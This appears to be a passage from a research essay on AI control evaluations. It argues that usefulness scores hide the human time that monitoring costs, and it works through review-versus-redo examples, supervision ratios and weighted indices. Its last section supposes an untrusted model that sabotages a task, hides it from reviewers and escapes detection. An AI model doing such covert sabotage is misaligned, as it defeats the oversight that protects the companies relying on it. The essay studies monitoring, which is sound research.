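
If reviewers have other work to do, a usefulness score that leaves out their time can rank two arrangements in the wrong order. Suppose the untrusted model alone solves 80 of 100 tasks, and a company can choose between two arrangements. Arrangement A solves more tasks than arrangement B but often requires human review, while B rarely requires it. Each review takes ten minutes, and staff spend 60 minutes redoing each unsolved task by hand.

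| | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 76 | 70 |
| Usefulness score | 0.95 | 0.875 |
| Items sent to a person | 60 | 10 |
| Time spent on review | 600 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Time spent redoing unsolved tasks | 1,440 minutes | 1,800 minutes |
| Total human time | 2,040 minutes | 1,900 minutes |

B has the lower score but takes 140 fewer minutes of people's time.

If the model worked alone, staff would spend 1,200 minutes redoing its 20 failures. Monitoring therefore adds 840 minutes under A and 700 under B. The usefulness score reflects only the time spent redoing the extra unsolved tasks, which is 240 of A's 840 minutes and 600 of B's 700.

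A needs 50 more reviews than B, and B leaves six more tasks to redo. A is therefore cheaper when:

50 × review time < 6 × redo time

A takes less time than B only if a review takes less than 12% of the time needed to redo a task. For a 60-minute task, that is 7.2 minutes. If reviewers only had to approve single commands, they might need a few seconds for each, and A would take much less time. Reviewing professional work takes much longer. With GDPval's times (109 minutes to review a task and 404 to do it), A would take about 16,200 minutes and B about 13,200.

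The comparison also assumes that every unsolved task takes equally long to redo. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) points out that 20% of cases can account for 40% of the work if they take twice as long as the average case. AI models probably fail more often on harder tasks. If the six extra tasks that B leaves unsolved would take a person more than 83 minutes each on average, A takes less human time even with ten-minute reviews.

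The comparison also assumes that staff recognise failures without spending time on it. In practice, someone may have to check all 100 results to find the bad ones. If a safety review also serves as this check, both arrangements need 1,000 minutes of reviewing, and the totals become 2,440 minutes for A and 2,800 for B. Failures that nobody finds become escaped defects, and then the better choice also depends on the break-even cost of a defect.

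Finally, the example assumes that both arrangements are equally safe. This assumption needs testing, because A's 60 reviews take ten hours, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* found in simulations that a reviewer who gets tired can catch less when given more to review.

The example shows that a company can't tell from scores of 0.95 and 0.875 which arrangement will cost it less, though it relies on too many assumptions to show that fewer reviews are generally better. The problem also occurs outside invented examples, since Chatrath and colleagues found two systems with almost the same accuracy that needed very different amounts of review.

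The difference in usefulness may also be less certain than the difference in human workload. A gap of six tasks in 100 could easily be luck, unlike a gap of 50 reviews. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) reports that two coding agents' scores differed by 14.6 percentage points on 48 shared tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, although the higher-scoring agent cost five times as much to run ($170.78 compared with $34.16).

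### What each measure records

Adding human-factors measures to a control evaluation would fill only some of the gaps. The table covers five costs of monitoring.

| Cost | Usefulness score | NASA-TLX | Situation-awareness probes | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer effort | Missed: a solved task counts the same however much review it took | Recorded: reviewers rate their effort and mental demand, though not their hours | Missed: a right answer doesn't show how much work went into knowing it | Partly recorded: only if the hours include reviewers' time |
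| Delay | Partly recorded: only when a task runs out of time | Partly recorded: waiting may raise frustration or time pressure | Missed: the questions are about the work, not the queue | Partly recorded: a team can finish many tasks a day while each one waits for hours |
| Computing cost | Partly recorded: only if the test limits computing | Missed: reviewers don't experience the bill | Missed: the questions don't concern cost | Missed: it counts work per hour, not per dollar |
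| Escaped defects | Partly recorded: a defect counts only if the test's grader finds it | Missed: reviewers can't rate mistakes they don't know about | Partly recorded: only if a question happens to concern the defect | Partly recorded: defects found later should be subtracted, but often aren't |
| Deskilling | Missed: the model does the tasks | Missed: the form covers one session | Missed: people can follow work they could no longer do | Missed: AI can keep output high while unaided skill falls |

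Only one of the 20 cells is fully recorded, and even in that cell a low rating may mean that the reviewer stopped reading. Dissanayake and colleagues similarly conclude that people's activity, their confidence, or the correctness of the final result alone can't show whether they are really overseeing an agent.

Deskilling needs its own long-term test, but delay and computing cost are much easier to measure. The computer running the evaluation can log both, so researchers can report them without questionnaires or participants.

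### Supervision compared with doing the work

Control evaluations can account for the burden on people by counting how often a system interrupts them. *JarvisBench* (2026) tests an AI assistant that works between a person and other agents and can ask the person for help. The paper divides the improvement in the agents' average score by the average number of requests per task. A result of 0.34 means that each request raised the score by an average of 34% of the full scale.

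Requests are easy to count, but one that takes ten seconds to answer counts the same as one that takes an hour. The ratio is also misleading when oversight lowers the score, as monitoring often does, because more requests then improve it. Arrangement A loses four points and makes 0.6 requests per task, for a ratio of −0.07. B loses ten points and makes 0.1 requests per task, for a ratio of −1.0. If A interrupted people twice as often for the same result, its ratio would improve to −0.03. This isn't a problem for JarvisBench, which measures whether asking for help was worthwhile, but it makes the ratio unsuitable for control evaluations.

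Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, compare supervision with the effort of doing the task by hand:

supervision ratio = human effort with the agent ÷ human effort without it

A ratio of zero means the agent needs no oversight. At 1, supervising it is as much work as doing the task, and above 1 the agent creates more work than it removes. The paper is a proposal for personal agents and reports no measurements, but the ratio is easy to understand and would work for monitoring too. If each of the 100 tasks in the example takes 60 minutes by hand, they take 6,000 minutes in total. The ratio is then 0.10 for A and about 0.02 for B if it includes only review time, but 0.34 for A and 0.32 for B if it also includes the time spent redoing tasks. Anyone who publishes the ratio therefore has to state which work it includes.

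Wu and colleagues define effort as a weighted sum of how often people step in, how long they spend supervising, how complex their decisions are and how much responsibility they carry. Nobody has established how many minutes of supervision equal one difficult decision, so two teams with identical logs could choose different weights and publish different ratios. A ratio based on time alone is easier to check but leaves out the other three factors.

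Like estimates of time saved, the ratio would also look better if people became slower at doing the work by hand.

Canale's version of the ratio compares all the human hours a process needs before and after automation, including time spent on exceptions, corrections and upkeep. In an invented organisation with 140 full-time staff, software takes over the same share of cases in each of four scenarios. The number of staff still needed ranges from 44 to 169, depending on how long the remaining cases take and how much reviewing, rework and upkeep the software creates.

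Maintenance time matters most when it is spread over few tasks. In another of Canale's examples, a team handles 100 reviews a month, but only five are of one type. Those five would take 120 hours by hand but take 174 with automation, including 66 for maintaining the system, even though automation cuts the team's total hours by more than half. Monitoring systems also need someone to maintain them and update their checks, and a test on 100 tasks won't show how long that takes.

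### One combined score or several figures?

Wu and colleagues combine the supervision ratio with the value of the agent's work in a single index:

index = net value − λ × supervision ratio

Net value is the benefit to the user minus the agent's running costs, rescaled to between −1 and 1. The weight λ sets how heavily supervision counts. The index subtracts the ratio instead of dividing by it so that more supervision always lowers the score, even for a bad agent. The index has no lower limit, so that an agent that creates a huge amount of work scores worse than one that creates a moderate amount.

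The choice of λ can decide which arrangement wins. As a simplification, use the share of tasks solved as the net value, and count only review time in the ratio:

| λ | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 − 0.05 = 0.71 | 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.76 − 0.10 = 0.66 | 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68 |

The order reverses at λ = 0.72. When λ is 1, a minute of review counts the same as a minute spent doing the task, so the index agrees with the totals in minutes. A company might choose a lower value if its reviewers are paid less than the people who redo the tasks, or a higher one if reviewing exhausts them. Either choice is reasonable, but a reader who sees only the scores, 0.66 and 0.68, can't tell that they depend on it.

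Other combined scores vary widely in how much their weights affect the rankings. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a ranking of 4,576 language models based on six benchmarks. When the weights were drawn at random, the top model changed in 38% of trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics. By contrast, *StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents that run online shops, found that its top four models and its last-place model kept their ranks under three sets of weights.

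Weights matter most when one option is better on one measure and worse on another, as with A and B, which is also when a company most needs guidance. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a test of how well people can govern robots and similar systems, has 22 adjustable weights and acknowledges that none is based on evidence. It reports the separate scores next to the total, so readers who dislike the weights can ignore them.

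Lijo sets no standard price for a defect, because a wrong figure in a board memo and a wrong colour on a slide do different amounts of harm. Lijo also records the cost of computing in money, separately from time in minutes. The same approach would suit control evaluations, since researchers know how many reviews an arrangement needed but not what a particular company pays its reviewers.

For each arrangement, researchers could report:

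- the number of tasks solved under monitoring and by the model alone, with a 95% interval for the usefulness score
- the share of simulated attacks stopped, and whether real people did the reviewing or the researchers assumed how accurate they would be
- the number of items sent to people per 100 tasks, and the average minutes per item
- the delay added to a typical task and to the slowest tenth of tasks
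- the extra computing cost per task
- the share of accepted results with a defect, with and without monitoring, according to an auditor who doesn't know which is which

Others have proposed similar lists. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends tracking elapsed time, computing, questions to people and calls to automatic evaluators. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds mental load and the quality of people's interventions. When real reviewers take part for long enough, researchers could collect all six NASA-TLX ratings and ask situation-awareness questions.

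Most items on the list would add little work to an evaluation. Only the review times and the audit always need people, and for the review times it may be enough to have a few reviewers time several dozen reviews under each arrangement. Nobody would have to work without AI, so the study would avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second trial. Researchers would have to repeat the timings when a new model produced longer or more complicated work, but they could reuse the number of reviews and the formula. Delay is harder to measure in a test because it depends on how many reviewers a company employs, so researchers should state the number they assumed.

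Kapoor and colleagues set a precedent for showing costs separately by plotting each agent's accuracy against its price without merging the two. On one scientific benchmark, o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30% at about five times the price, and readers can decide whether three points are worth the money. Kapoor and colleagues measure costs in dollars and tokens (the units of text that models process), and a control evaluation could add minutes of human time in the same way.

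### What human costs can't show

Human-factors measures describe what the work does to people, which the usefulness score leaves out, but none of them tests whether an arrangement is safe against a malicious model. If a model sabotages one task in 100 and hides it well, the reviewer could still report a moderate workload, correctly answer every question about the agent's ordinary work and approve results at a good pace. An auditor who was asked to look for ordinary mistakes might miss the sabotage too.

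A company that compared arrangements only by the human effort they require would probably leave the model unmonitored. In the example, using the model alone takes 1,200 minutes of human time, 700 fewer than arrangement B. The figures on human effort are therefore useful only for choosing among arrangements that have already passed the same safety test.
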